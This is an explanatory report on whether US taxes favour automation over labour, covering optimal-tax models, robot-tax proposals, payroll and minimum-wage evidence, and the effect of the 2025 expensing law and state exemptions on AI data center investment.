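Here m reflects how much the government needs revenue. Each e is an elasticity of supply, the percentage by which people save or work more when the share they keep after tax rises by 1 percent. The final term lowers the tax on labor because employment is already too low. The researchers set e(capital) at 0.65 and e(labor) at 0.7. To raise the revenue the government needs, m must be about 0.24, which gives tax rates of 26.65 percent on capital and 18.22 percent on labor.

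### The simulated gains

The next table shows the researchers' estimates of the effect of moving from the tax system of the 2010s to each alternative.

| Policy | Labor tax | Capital tax | Automation tax | Employment | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010s system | 25.5% | 10% | none | – | 56.0% |
| Best taxes | 18.2% | 26.7% | none | +4.02% | 56.8% |
| Automation tax alone | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% | 57.9% |
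| Automation tax and lower capital tax | 25.5% | 8.4% | 12.9% | +1.59% | 58.4% |
| Automation tax and lower labor tax | 24.9% | 10% | 13.1% | +1.96% | 58.5% |

With a 10.15 percent automation tax, firms automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15 percent. National output falls by 0.1 percent, because the machines that firms give up would have saved them little money. Under the best taxes, people gain the equivalent of a 0.38 percent increase in consumption. This is much less than the increase in employment, because people give up time to do the extra work.

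Most of the 4.02 percent gain probably comes from making work more rewarding, and a smaller part from reduced automation. A separate simulation starts from the taxes of 2000 and compares two tax cuts that use the same amount of revenue. Cutting the tax on capital from 20 to 10 percent, as the government did, raises employment by 1.01 percent at a cost of about $163,000 per job. Cutting the tax on labor to 21 percent raises employment by 3.56 percent at about $46,000 per job, even though the range of tasks that firms automate shrinks by less than 1 percent.

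The model's predicted cost per job for the tax cuts on capital is more than three times the $20,000 to $50,000 that Garrett and colleagues estimated for bonus depreciation from county data. That estimate may be too low, and the two calculations cover different tax cuts. But the model was not fitted to any measured response of jobs to tax breaks, so its figures are predictions based on assumptions.

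One of those assumptions, that capital loses 5.5 percent of its value a year, probably makes the effect on automation too large, because equipment loses value much faster. At a 4 percent return after tax, raising the effective rate from 10 to 26.65 percent makes the model's capital about 10 percent more expensive to use, but would make equipment only about 5 percent more expensive. The estimates also changed between drafts. Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), a summary written for the conference on the paper, gives an employment gain of 6.5 percent and best tax rates of 9 percent on labor and 22 percent on capital.

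### How readily savers respond to taxes

The assumed supply elasticity of capital drew the most criticism at the conference. Eric Zwick, who coauthored the main study of bonus depreciation, cited estimates of 6 to 14 from an earlier study of the policy. Robert Hall of Stanford argued that wealthy people supply most capital, so the behavior of ordinary savers hardly matters. He also argued that a very high elasticity would lower the best tax on capital to about 10 percent. Lawrence Katz of Harvard noted that capital can also move abroad.

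The formulas' results depend heavily on this number. The next table gives their solutions for about the same revenue in each case, with labor and capital income held fixed.

| Supply elasticity of capital | Best labor tax | Best capital tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 18% | 27% |
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 24% | 13% |
| 6 | 28% | 5% |

The tax system of the 2010s was close to optimal if the elasticity is 2, while the system after the 2017 act is about optimal if the elasticity is 6.

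Acemoglu replied that studies of investment measure how much capital firms want, which can change quickly even if the country's total savings do not. The researchers took their elasticity of 0.65 from studies of wealth taxes in Denmark and other small countries, which found elasticities of 0.2 to 0.65 over four to eight years. Long-run estimates for the very wealthy reach 1.15, or 1.9 if investments earn more. The evidence therefore supports a figure between 0.65 and 2. The US tax system of the 2010s was clearly biased against labor if the true figure is near the bottom of that range, but nearly neutral if it is near the top.

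Zwick also objected that the model includes frictions in the labor market but none in the capital market, although many firms struggle to borrow. When Acemoglu and colleagues added a friction of the same size for capital, the gains roughly halved. Katz suggested that American workers have lost bargaining power since the 1980s. If so, the gap between wages and the value of workers' time has narrowed, which weakens the case for protecting employment through the tax system.

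Another of Zwick's objections is that bonus depreciation is worth little when interest rates are low, so machines would have to replace workers very easily for it to explain much automation. The researchers' estimates may also miss the higher taxes firms pay later, once they have used up their deductions. Bonus depreciation changes the cost of using equipment only slightly, which supports Zwick's point about automation. But this objection is weaker for firms short of cash, which gain more from an early deduction.

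### Whether a government could tax the right machines

Tax authorities cannot see which task a machine takes over or how much money it saves. Katz gave the example of self-driving trucks, which might replace many drivers for a small saving and so be a target for the tax, but might also make long-distance transport so cheap that new markets and local delivery jobs appear. Katz also cited research that found automation raised employment in French industries that face foreign competition. A tax on automation in those industries could reduce employment by helping foreign producers.

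Firms would also relabel machines to avoid the tax. Zwick pointed out that bonus depreciation has already created an industry of consultants who reclassify parts of buildings as equipment so that firms can deduct them sooner. As *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (Hemel 2020) shows, linking the tax to layoffs would speed up the decline of businesses that still employ people. A bar that replaces a bartender with a machine would pay the tax, but a new bar that opens with machines would pay nothing because it never laid anyone off.

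Acemoglu accepted that the practical side of an automation tax needs more thought. His fallback was to cut payroll taxes and reduce the tax breaks for capital, which would leave the choice of machines to firms. Katz preferred wage subsidies for the workers most at risk from automation. Neither policy would require classifying machines.

### Equal to wages, or untaxed?

Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank that favors lower taxes on investment, disputes that there is any bias to correct. Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* relies mainly on a study of 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, which found that robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours worked, though low-skilled workers may have lost some hours. The evidence from Chinese cities and American local labor markets in earlier sections is less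 favorable, so the effects of robots on workers vary by place.

Watson also cites estimates by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that average taxes on labor were only slightly higher than those on capital in 2018. Those averages include taxes on the profits from buildings, old machines and market power. But a firm deciding whether to buy a new machine cares about the tax on that machine, which Watson agrees is close to zero under full expensing. Watson favors this because firms can already deduct wages immediately, so expensing treats machines and workers alike.

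That is true of the corporate income tax, but payroll and personal income taxes still apply to wages. Hemel argues that these taxes do not make workers more expensive for firms, because economists generally find that workers bear the whole payroll tax through lower pay. If so, a firm would pay the same total for a worker with or without the tax. The effective rate of 25.5 percent would then discourage people from working but would not directly encourage firms to replace them.

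Hemel also shows that, contrary to a common claim, firms do not gain from buying a robot because they can deduct its cost sooner than wages. Suppose a worker would earn $100,000 in equal parts over seven years. At a 10 percent interest rate, those wages are worth about $69,500 today, so the fair comparison is with a robot that costs $69,500. With full expensing, a firm that buys the robot can deduct that sum in the first year. A firm that hires the worker can put the same sum into another investment, deduct that, and draw on it to pay the wages. The tax therefore favors neither choice, as an after-tax price of 1 implies.

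In Hemel's view, whether the tax system favors capital depends on what it is compared with. Suppose two people each earn $10 and pay 40 percent tax. One spends the remaining $6 at once, and the other saves it for a period at 10 percent interest. The saver ends up with $6.36 under an income tax, which also taxes the interest at 40 percent, and $6.60 under a consumption tax, which in effect leaves the interest untaxed. If the interest is taxed at 20 percent, the saver ends up with $6.48, which is better than under an income tax but worse than under a consumption tax. The United States taxes some returns on capital lightly and others heavily, so its system falls between the two.

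This does not defeat the argument by Acemoglu and colleagues, who derive their benchmark from supply elasticities and do not assume that an income tax is ideal. But the two disputes are closely related, because the best tax on capital in their formulas approaches zero, the consumption-tax benchmark, as the supply elasticity of capital rises.

Hemel also argues that a robot is largely the work of the engineers who designed it, and that engineers pay tax too, often at higher rates than the workers whom robots replace. If labor accounts for about 56 percent of a machine's value, as it does for the rest of the economy's output, taxes on that labor make up about 14 percent of the machine's price. The simple version of the researchers' model leaves out these taxes because it treats capital as coming from a stock of goods that nobody had to work to produce. In the earlier example, the $99 machine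 would include about $16 in tax instead of $2. Replacing the worker would then cost the country about $20 instead of $34, if the engineers would otherwise not have worked. The bias toward machines is therefore smaller than the effective tax rates suggest, but it does not disappear.

### The gap after the 2025 law

The 2025 law made full expensing permanent and extended it to factory buildings. The Congressional Research Service estimated how these changes affected effective tax rates on corporate investment.

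| Asset | Before the law, 2025 | After the law | Change in yearly cost of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | −2.5% |
| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% | −1.7% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% | −1.7% |
| Factory buildings | 23.5% | 1.8% | −15.5% |

For unincorporated businesses, the rate on equipment fell to −2.9 percent and the rate on software to −5.5 percent, so the tax system now slightly subsidizes both.

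The law kept the payroll tax at 15.3 percent and extended the income tax cuts already in force in 2025. The effective tax on labor is therefore probably still about 25 percent, and the gap between it and the tax on equipment has grown from roughly 15 percentage points in the 2010s to more than 20. This comparison is approximate because the Congressional Research Service uses the statutory corporate tax rate, while Acemoglu and colleagues use the tax that companies actually paid.

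The effect on costs is again much smaller than the change in tax rates. The rate on ready-made software fell by more than 18 percentage points, but software became only 1.7 percent cheaper to use because most of its yearly cost is its loss of value. Government borrowing may cancel some of this gain. Brookings (2026) notes that in major models, the larger deficits under the law reduce national saving, which lowers future income either by raising interest rates and crowding out private investment or by increasing debts to foreigners. If investors required an after-tax return half a percentage point higher, equipment would become almost 3 percent more expensive to use, which would offset the 2.5 percent reduction in that cost under the law.

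### Do firms buy more machines when labor costs more?

If machines replace workers easily, a higher tax on labor should lead firms to buy more machines, and a lower tax should lead them to buy fewer. Sweden's payroll tax cut provides a test of the second prediction. Between 2007 and 2009, the tax that employers pay for young workers fell from 31.4 to 15.5 percent. The cut made young workers about 12 percent cheaper to employ, a far larger change than most write-offs make to the price of a machine.

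In *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) used administrative records to compare young workers who qualified for the payroll tax cut with slightly older ones who did not. The cut raised youth employment by 2 to 3 percentage points but did not raise young workers' take-home pay relative to the older group's. Employers therefore kept the saving at first, contrary to the standard view that Hemel cites. Firms with many young workers then expanded, hiring more people, raising pay for workers of all ages and increasing their capital. These effects appeared stronger at firms with limited access to credit.

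In Sweden, cheaper labor did not reduce investment, because firms used the extra money to grow. This is the scale effect. Firms short of credit responded much like those in studies of bonus depreciation. The result does not rule out that firms replace workers with machines when labor becomes expensive, because the tax cut covered only young workers and so also gave employers a reason to favor them over older ones.

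In Finland, employers' payroll tax rates used to depend partly on how much depreciation they claimed, so firms on either side of a threshold paid different rates. In *Using Payroll Tax Variation to Unpack the Black Box of Firm-Level Production*, Benzarti and Harju (2021) used these thresholds to show that firms facing the higher rate employed fewer people but did not replace them with more capital. Buying machines could raise a firm's payroll tax rate by increasing its depreciation, which may have discouraged firms from replacing workers.

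Minimum wages raise the cost of low-paid workers in particular, and employers cannot offset the increase by paying those workers less. In *People Versus Machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2018) used American household surveys from 1980 to 2015 to compare states and years with different minimum wages. They classified a job as automatable if it involved mostly routine tasks. A $1 increase in the minimum wage reduced the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were automatable by about 0.4 percentage points. Low-skilled workers in such jobs also became more likely to lose them, especially older workers in manufacturing.

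The surveys do not record machines, so the study cannot show that firms automated the jobs that disappeared. Some firms may have closed, cut output or moved work abroad. Still, routine jobs fell more than others, and Tuzel and Zhang found the same pattern in their study of tax breaks for equipment.

Studies of Chinese manufacturers measure capital directly. Minimum wages in China vary between cities and counties. *Firm Response to Competitive Shocks* (Hau, Huang and Wang, 2020) uses increases between 2002 and 2008 and compares firms by how many low-wage workers they employed. After an increase, low-wage firms replaced labor with capital faster and their employment grew more slowly. Their productivity also rose faster, mainly at less productive private and foreign-owned firms. State-owned firms did not improve in the same way. *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China* (Fan, Hu and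 Tang, 2021) finds that firms were more likely to adopt robots where minimum wages rose.

The Chinese results are the best evidence that expensive labor leads firms to buy machines. This may be partly because a minimum wage raises the cost of the workers whom machines replace most easily, while a general payroll tax also raises the cost of the engineers and operators whom machines require. However, cities tend to raise minimum wages when their economies are growing, and growth could itself increase investment. Comparing firms within the same city reduces this problem, unless growth helps low-wage firms more than others.

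These studies suggest that cutting payroll taxes in the United States would raise employment more reliably than it would reduce automation. This agrees with the simulation in which a lower labor tax raised employment by 3.56 percent and hardly changed the range of automated tasks.

### The robot taxes that theory recommends

Other economists have asked whether a government should tax robots to reduce inequality, since robots lower the pay of some workers and raise the pay of others. If a government could tell exactly who had lost, it could compensate them directly without interfering with production. In practice it can observe only people's incomes, so a tax on robots can help by supporting the wages of routine workers, though it also reduces output somewhat.

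In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning derived a formula for calculating the best tax on robots from estimates of how robots affect wages at different income levels. For the United States, the formula gives a tax of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They also found that the best tax can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* models robots that replace routine workers and help others. In principle, the best policy could be either a tax or a subsidy, because robots may also affect inequality between well-paid workers and the low-paid workers they do not replace. For the United States, the best policy is a small tax with small benefits, and both the tax and its benefits become negligible as robots get cheaper.

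In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles take into account that people choose their occupations when they are young. Routine workers already in the labor force cannot easily switch, so a robot tax helps them. Younger people can train for other jobs, and a permanent tax would weaken their reason to do so. The best robot tax therefore falls to zero once today's routine workers have retired.

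Acemoglu and colleagues propose a much higher automation tax, of 10 to 13 percent, because they aim to raise employment in a country that taxes labor too heavily. Their tax applies only to machines that save firms little money. Taxing every robot at that rate would also discourage the machines that save the most.

A robot tax of 1 to 3.7 percent would modestly reduce robot purchases, by about 3 to 10 percent. This estimate assumes a price elasticity of about 3, the rough figure for Japanese firms. A government could get a similar result without a new tax by ending full expensing for robots, which would raise their after-tax price by almost 3 percent if the law treats them as five-year equipment.

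## The 2025 US write-off and spending on AI data centers

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 lowered the after-tax cost of machines by making full expensing permanent, just as technology companies were increasing their spending on data centers, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI models. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that this spending will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. Relative to the economy, that would be more than past booms in railroads, highways or telecommunications.

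### What Congress changed

*A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (Brosy 2025) lists the cost estimates from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation for each change.

| Spending | Old rule | New rule | Cost, 2025 to 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and ready-made software | First-year bonus of 40% in 2025, 20% in 2026, none from 2027 | 100% deduction in the first year | $363 billion |
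| Domestic research | Deduction spread over five years | 100% deduction in the first year | $141 billion |
| Interest on loans | Deduction capped at 30% of earnings after depreciation | Deduction capped at 30% of earnings before depreciation | $61 billion |

The new rule for equipment covers a data center's servers but not its building. Congress also let manufacturers expense new factories, but a data center makes no physical goods, so its owner still writes off the building over 39 years.

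The change to the interest cap helps companies that own a lot of equipment. Suppose a data center operator earns $10 billion before interest and depreciation and has $6 billion of depreciation. It could deduct up to $1.2 billion of interest under the old rule and can deduct up to $3 billion under the new one. Without this change, full expensing could have left companies that borrow with almost no interest deduction in the year they bought servers, because writing off all the servers at once could leave them with almost no earnings after depreciation.

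Much of the cost of full expensing comes from companies taking deductions sooner. Brosy expects the equipment rule to cost $302 billion in the 15 years after 2034, or about $20 billion a year, down from $36 billion a year in the first decade. Batchelder (2026), in *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense*, puts the ten-year cost of expensing at about $2 trillion. This estimate is much higher because Batchelder compares expensing with a schedule close to the actual wear and tear of equipment, while the committee compares it with the faster schedules already in the law.

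### The 2022 rule on research costs

From 1954 to 2021, American companies could deduct research costs immediately. The 2017 tax act ended this from 2022, mainly to offset the revenue lost to its tax cuts. Many executives expected Congress to repeal the change before it took effect, but it did not. Companies then had to deduct 10 percent of the cost of domestic research in the first year, 20 percent in each of the next four years and 10 percent in the sixth. The rule also covered software developers' pay. At a 7 percent discount rate, it raised the after-tax cost of research by about 4 percent.

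*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) measured the response by comparing 918 listed companies whose financial years end in December with fewer than 100 whose years end in September, October or November. The rule applied to financial years that began in 2022, so it covered the first group's 2022 accounts but not yet the second's.

The affected companies' tax payments rose by about 10 percentage points as a share of profits. Their research spending fell by 4.5 percent relative to the other companies, which implies a price elasticity of about 1.1. Among the third of companies that spend most on research relative to their size, research spending fell by 11.6 percent, or about $18 billion in total, an elasticity of almost 3. Companies short of cash made the cuts. Others kept up their research and reduced share buybacks and equipment investment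 instead.

The rule took far more cash from companies in the first year than its effect on the price suggests. The average company in the study spent $304 million a year on research. Deducting that at once would have saved $63.8 million in tax, but the new rule cut the first-year saving to $6.4 million. The strong response of cash-poor companies therefore fits the evidence from bonus depreciation.

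The estimate for research-heavy companies is less reliable than the average one. Many of these companies develop drugs and have no taxable profit, so the rule cost them little, but falling biotech share prices in 2022 made it harder for them to raise money. The comparison would remove that effect only if the small group of unaffected companies included enough similar firms. The average estimate stays the same size but is no longer statistically significant when the study counts only companies that reported the rule's effect in their accounts.

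The effect on software jobs is harder to measure. Quartz linked the rule to the loss of half a million technology jobs. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers from The Pragmatic Engineer, shows how the rule could force a small firm to cut staff. In its example, a firm with $1 million of revenue and $1 million of programmers' pay makes no profit. But in 2022 it could deduct only $100,000 of that pay, so it owed $189,000 in tax, nearly the cost of one engineer. Thomson Reuters quotes a letter to Congress from small-business owners, many of whom had frozen hiring or suspended projects to pay the tax.

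The rule is still unlikely to explain most of the layoffs. If the whole $18 billion cut in research spending had been pay, it would have amounted to 90,000 jobs at $200,000 per engineer. The study leaves out private companies, so the true number could be higher, but it would have to be more than five times as high to reach half a million. The Pragmatic Engineer also concludes that the rule was probably not the main cause of the fall in hiring, and blames the end of near-zero interest rates.

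The 2025 law restored the immediate deduction for domestic research and let firms with yearly revenue below about $31 million claim it retroactively to 2022. Firms must still write off research done abroad over 15 years, which gives them a reason to employ researchers and programmers in the United States.

### The fall in corporate tax payments

Corporate tax payments have fallen while profits have grown, although the two usually rise together. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) reports that payments are down 25 percent, or $96 billion, after a 15 percent fall the year before. Microsoft's current tax bill dropped from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion in a year. *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Meta's federal income tax fell from $9.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion the next year, on roughly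 the same profit.

In September 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Tina Smith and Jeff Merkley asked Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet how much they had deducted for AI and data centers under the 2025 law, and how they had lobbied for it. Companies do not publish these deductions. They pay tax in quarterly installments with little explanation, so forecasters must wait for the annual returns to see how much of the fall in tax payments comes from AI spending.

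By a rough calculation, it could account for most of the fall. Under the old schedule, a company buying $1,000 of servers in 2026 would have deducted $360 in the first year. It now deducts the full $1,000 and saves an extra $134 in tax that year, but has nothing left to deduct later. In present value, at a 7 percent discount rate, it gains only about $18. Goldman Sachs, which Faler cites, expects AI spending in the United States to approach $600 billion in 2026. If all of that went to servers and every buyer had enough taxable profit, the write-off would lower tax payments in 2026 by about $80 billion, of which only about $11 billion would be a lasting gain.

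The true reduction is smaller because some of the money is spent on buildings, and because companies that expensed servers in 2025 have no deductions left on them in 2026. The total is also lower because many companies finished paying a one-time tax on past foreign profits in 2025, and because the government refunded tariffs after the Supreme Court struck them down. The Treasury also loosened the corporate minimum tax, which would have taken back some of the new deductions from the largest companies. *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026) puts Meta's gain from a Treasury change at $8 billion.

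Tax rates in company accounts are a poor guide to these effects. According to the National Taxpayers Union (2026), which campaigns for lower taxes, Meta reported an effective tax rate of 87 percent for the third quarter of 2025. Meta had written off $16 billion of tax savings that it no longer expected to use, partly because the new deductions had made them worthless. ITEP's *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* calculates that Meta's federal income tax for 2025 came to 3.5 percent of its profits.

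### How much of the spending the write-off caused

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October 2026 that they planned to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, which would be an increase of 80 percent.

Under the old schedule, the after-tax price of a server in 2026 would have been 1.023 at a 7 percent discount rate. Full expensing lowers it to 1, a cut of about 2.3 percent. The table multiplies this cut by elasticities from earlier sections and applies the result to the four companies' planned spending.

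| Elasticity | Source | Extra spending in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Congressional Research Service midpoint | 1.4% | $10 billion |
| 0.8 | HMRC, British companies | 1.8% | $13 billion |
| 4.4 | Zwick and Mahon, largest American firms | 10% | $68 billion |
| 7.2 | Zwick and Mahon, average American firm | 17% | $105 billion |

The highest figure that suits companies of this size is 4.4, so between 90 and 99 percent of the planned spending would have happened without the 2025 law. Even with a figure of 7.2, the share would be 86 percent.

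These estimates are probably too high, because they treat all of the spending as eligible. The four companies also buy land, put up buildings and equip data centers abroad, and the full write-off covers none of these. Large companies can borrow cheaply too, and at a 5 percent discount rate instead of 7, the price cut shrinks to 1.7 percent.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the boom to the tax law. The write-off applies to equipment bought after January 19, 2025, so the after-tax price of a server was the same for nearly all of 2025 and 2026, yet spending rose by 80 percent. The law prevented a price increase that the old schedule would have caused. The 2.3 percent difference could explain the whole rise in spending only if the elasticity were about 25, which is far above any credible estimate.

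Matt Gardner of ITEP, a think tank that favors higher taxes on corporations, told Politico that the idea that tax laws are behind the spending "doesn't pass the laugh test". He argues that companies are racing to build because they expect AI to be highly profitable. If companies fear falling behind their rivals, a 2 percent increase in the cost of servers will not make them cancel a data center. The true response would then be near the bottom of the table. But a few projects may have been barely profitable, and a small price change would matter more for them.

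Forecasts for the whole economy are also modest. Brosy reports that the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, estimates that the changes for equipment, research and interest together will raise investment by 1.5 percent and the capital stock by 0.9 percent in 2035. The law as a whole, including its other tax cuts, would raise the capital stock by only 0.4 percent because of the government's extra borrowing. Business investment in the second quarter of 2026 was $178 billion higher than the Congressional Budget Office had projected, but Faler treats this as a reason to expect the tax breaks to cost more than planned, not as a result of them.

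The federal research credit could matter more to some companies than the write-off. Meta claims the credit on data center equipment, and in October 2026 senators gave the company a week to explain why. Meta replied that the facilities require real experimentation. A credit worth 2 percent of a server's cost would lower its after-tax price by more than full expensing does in 2026. If the IRS accepts such claims widely, the estimates in the table will understate the total effect of taxes on AI spending.

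The effect is even smaller for businesses that use AI. Most of them rent it, so the write-off benefits them only if the owner of the servers charges less. If servers make up half the cost of an AI service, a 2.3 percent cut in the price of servers lowers the cost of the service by a little over 1 percent.

### Cash, taxable profit and scarce chips

Companies short of cash responded most strongly to earlier write-offs, so the effect could grow as the AI boom uses up companies' cash. By late October 2026, The Next Web reported, the spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they invested more than their businesses brought in. The write-off gives them $134 more in the first year for every $1,000 of servers. But Alphabet and Meta chose to spend this much and can easily sell bonds, so their negative cash flow doesn't necessarily mean they are financially constrained.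 A smaller data center operator that pays high interest rates is more like the firms that responded strongly in Zwick and Mahon's study.

But such an operator may have no taxable profit, and the write-off is worth little until it does. Even very profitable companies can end up in this position. ITEP lists 88 profitable corporations that paid no federal income tax in 2025. Microsoft's $2.5 billion bill is the tax on about $12 billion of profit, which is a small fraction of the roughly $170 billion it planned to invest in 2026. Full expensing therefore becomes a weaker incentive when investment grows faster than profit.

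Shortages also limit the effect. If chip makers and power companies cannot supply more, a tax break raises prices instead of purchases, as Goolsbee found for the US investment tax credit. Suppose suppliers produce 1 percent more servers for each 1 percent rise in the list price, and buyers want 4.4 percent more for each 1 percent fall in after-tax cost. A tax break that would cut the after-tax cost by 2.3 percent at a given list price would then raise both the list price and the number of servers by about 1.9 percent, so sellers would receive most of the benefit. With unlimited supply, the number of servers would rise by 10 percent.

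The formula behind these numbers is

change in purchases = price cut × (D × S) / (D + S)

where D is the elasticity of demand and S is the elasticity of supply. If S is zero, purchases cannot change, however large D is. In the short run, power is probably the scarcer input, since a company can order more chips sooner than a utility can build a power station and the lines to go with it. A shortage of either would mean that the write-off has so far had less effect on the number of data centers than on their cost and on suppliers' profits.

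### Borrowing to build

Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (November 2026) argues that US tax law subsidizes corporate borrowing for data centers and so encourages debt that adds to financial risk. Companies are increasingly using debt to pay for data centers, according to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026).

The subsidy comes from combining two deductions. Full expensing already removes the corporate tax on an ordinary investment, so if the company can also deduct the interest on a loan for the machine, the government pays part of that interest.

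Suppose a company buys a $100 machine that brings in $107 a year later and is then worthless. It can borrow at 8 percent. Without taxes, it would owe $108 and lose $1. With full expensing, it saves $21 in tax at once and needs to borrow only $79. A year later it keeps $84.53 of the $107 after tax and repays $85.32, but the interest deduction saves it another $1.33. It gains 54 cents, even though the machine's 7 percent return is below the 8 percent interest rate. Batchelder criticizes expensing for making unprofitable projects profitable in this way. In this example, any machine with a return between 6.32 and 8 percent would be unprofitable before tax and profitable after tax.

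In the Congressional Research Service's estimates, a corporation's effective tax rate depends heavily on where it gets the money to invest. The rates include the taxes that its lenders and shareholders pay.

| Investment | Source of money | Before the 2025 law | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Shareholders | 16.1% | 9.3% |
| Equipment | Loans | −10.7% | −21.2% |
| Ready-made software | Shareholders | 24.5% | 7.8% |
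| Ready-made software | Loans | 3.4% | −23.3% |

Rates on loans are lower partly because much of the interest goes to retirement accounts, which pay no tax on it.

The Tax Policy Center's Thomas Brosy and Elena Patel estimated an even lower effective rate for computer equipment, −46 percent. In *What a Negative 46 Percent Tax Rate Means (And Does Not Mean)* (2026), Kyle Pomerleau of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, discusses how to interpret that figure. The rate applies only to the return on a server, so it is not a subsidy of nearly half the server's cost. If investors need 4 percent after tax, a rate of −46 percent means that the server must earn only about 2.7 percent before tax. If servers also lose 30 percent of their value each year, the yearly cost of using one falls from 34 to 32.7 percent of its price, or by less than 4 percent.

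Evidence on whether limits on interest deductions reduce investment is mixed. Brosy describes a study by Ruud de Mooij and Li Liu of multinational companies in 34 countries, which found less investment where the limits were tighter. A study of American tax returns by Jordan Richmond, Lucas Goodman and Adam Isen found that the cap introduced in 2018 had no economically significant effect on investment or total borrowing, although companies issued more shares. This fits the view that most companies fund the last few projects they take on with their own or shareholders' money, so the tax treatment of loans affects how they raise money more than how much they invest.

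That study covers 2013 to 2019, when interest rates were very low and losing an interest deduction cost little. AI companies may react differently if they have used up their own cash and must borrow for each additional data center. Interest rules could then affect how much they build as well as how they finance it. Brosy sees a strong case for restricting interest deductions further now that Congress has made expensing permanent, because allowing both expensing and interest deductions produces the negative tax rates.

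### State exemptions for data centers

State sales taxes affect the price of a server more than the federal write-off does. Walczak (2025), in *State Taxation of Data Centers*, reports that most states exempt servers and other data center equipment from sales tax, often only if the owner invests a certain amount or creates jobs. In Northern Virginia, where the sales tax is 6 percent, the exemption lowers the price by about 5.7 percent, two and a half times as much as full expensing does in 2026.

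Virginia has offered the exemption since 2010. According to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025), a company must generally invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs to qualify. If a company just meets these minimums and spends all the money on servers, the state and its local governments give up $9 million in tax revenue, or $180,000 for each job. They give up more each time the company replaces its servers.

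The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) evaluates such incentives for the Virginia legislature. Officials had valued the exemption at $80 million to $100 million a year, but better reporting raised the estimate to between $412 million and $685 million, according to *Economic Development Incentives 2024* (2024). The exemption made up 42 percent of the state's spending on incentives over the decade. By December 2025, JLARC had counted at least $2.7 billion in total savings for the companies.

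In 2019, JLARC estimated that 90 percent of the investment by companies that used the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. If a 6 percent higher price had really kept away 90 percent of the investment, the price elasticity would be

ln(0.10) / ln(1.06) ≈ −2.30 / 0.058 ≈ −40

This estimate is about nine times the elasticity for the largest American firms. It is plausible only because a company that wants a data center can choose among many states. It would be far too high as a measure of how the total number of data centers responds.

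It may also be too high for Virginia. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) calls Northern Virginia the largest data center market in the world, with 13 percent of global capacity, and attributes this to several factors, including its strong fiber-optic network. Some data centers also locate there without qualifying for the exemption. The *2022 Virginia Data Center Report* (2022), from the technology industry group NVTC, argues that the incentive helps attract these data centers too, presumably because they want to be near others. If so, an exemption may have been essential when Virginia was building its cluster but matter less now that the cluster exists.

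### Why ending an exemption may only move a data center

According to VACo, the association of Virginia's counties, JLARC's 2024 audit gave lawmakers the options of extending the exemption, adjusting it, or letting it expire in 2035 to slow the industry's growth and its demand for electricity. Khalil (2026), in *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse*, describes how lawmakers disagreed in 2026 over whether to end the exemption early, with opponents of ending it early worried about the state's reputation among businesses. The dispute held up the state budget for months.

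Virginia's compromise in June kept the exemption and added a capped tax on the electricity that data centers use, the first statewide tax of its kind (Taylor 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Lawmakers will probably return to the issue in 2028. Other states have also hesitated to end their exemptions. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend its exemption for two years, but the governor vetoed the bill. Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity in 2025 while extending the one for their equipment.

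States hesitate to end their tax breaks because other states offer competing ones. Texas fully exempts data center equipment from sales tax and can cut property tax by 50 or 75 percent for ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers*. Nevada offers up to 75 percent off property tax for as long as 20 years. If Virginia ended its exemption and a company built in Texas instead, Virginia would free up power capacity but lose local tax revenue. The company would still train the same AI models and sell the same services, including to customers in Virginia. Ohrn found a weaker form of this shift among manufacturers, where relocation explained perhaps a quarter to a third of the response to state tax breaks.

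If every state ended its exemption at once, servers would become about 6 percent more expensive in states with a tax rate like Northern Virginia's. With an elasticity between 0.6 and 4.4, companies would buy between 3 and 23 percent fewer of them. A drop near the high end of that range would be a substantial slowdown, but no state can cause it alone, and each state has a reason to keep its exemption while the others end theirs.

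Scarce electricity could weaken this competition. If a company can get power in Virginia years sooner than in Texas, it may stay in Virginia even if its servers cost 6 percent more there. A state with spare power can therefore tax data centers more heavily without losing them, at least until other states build more power stations.

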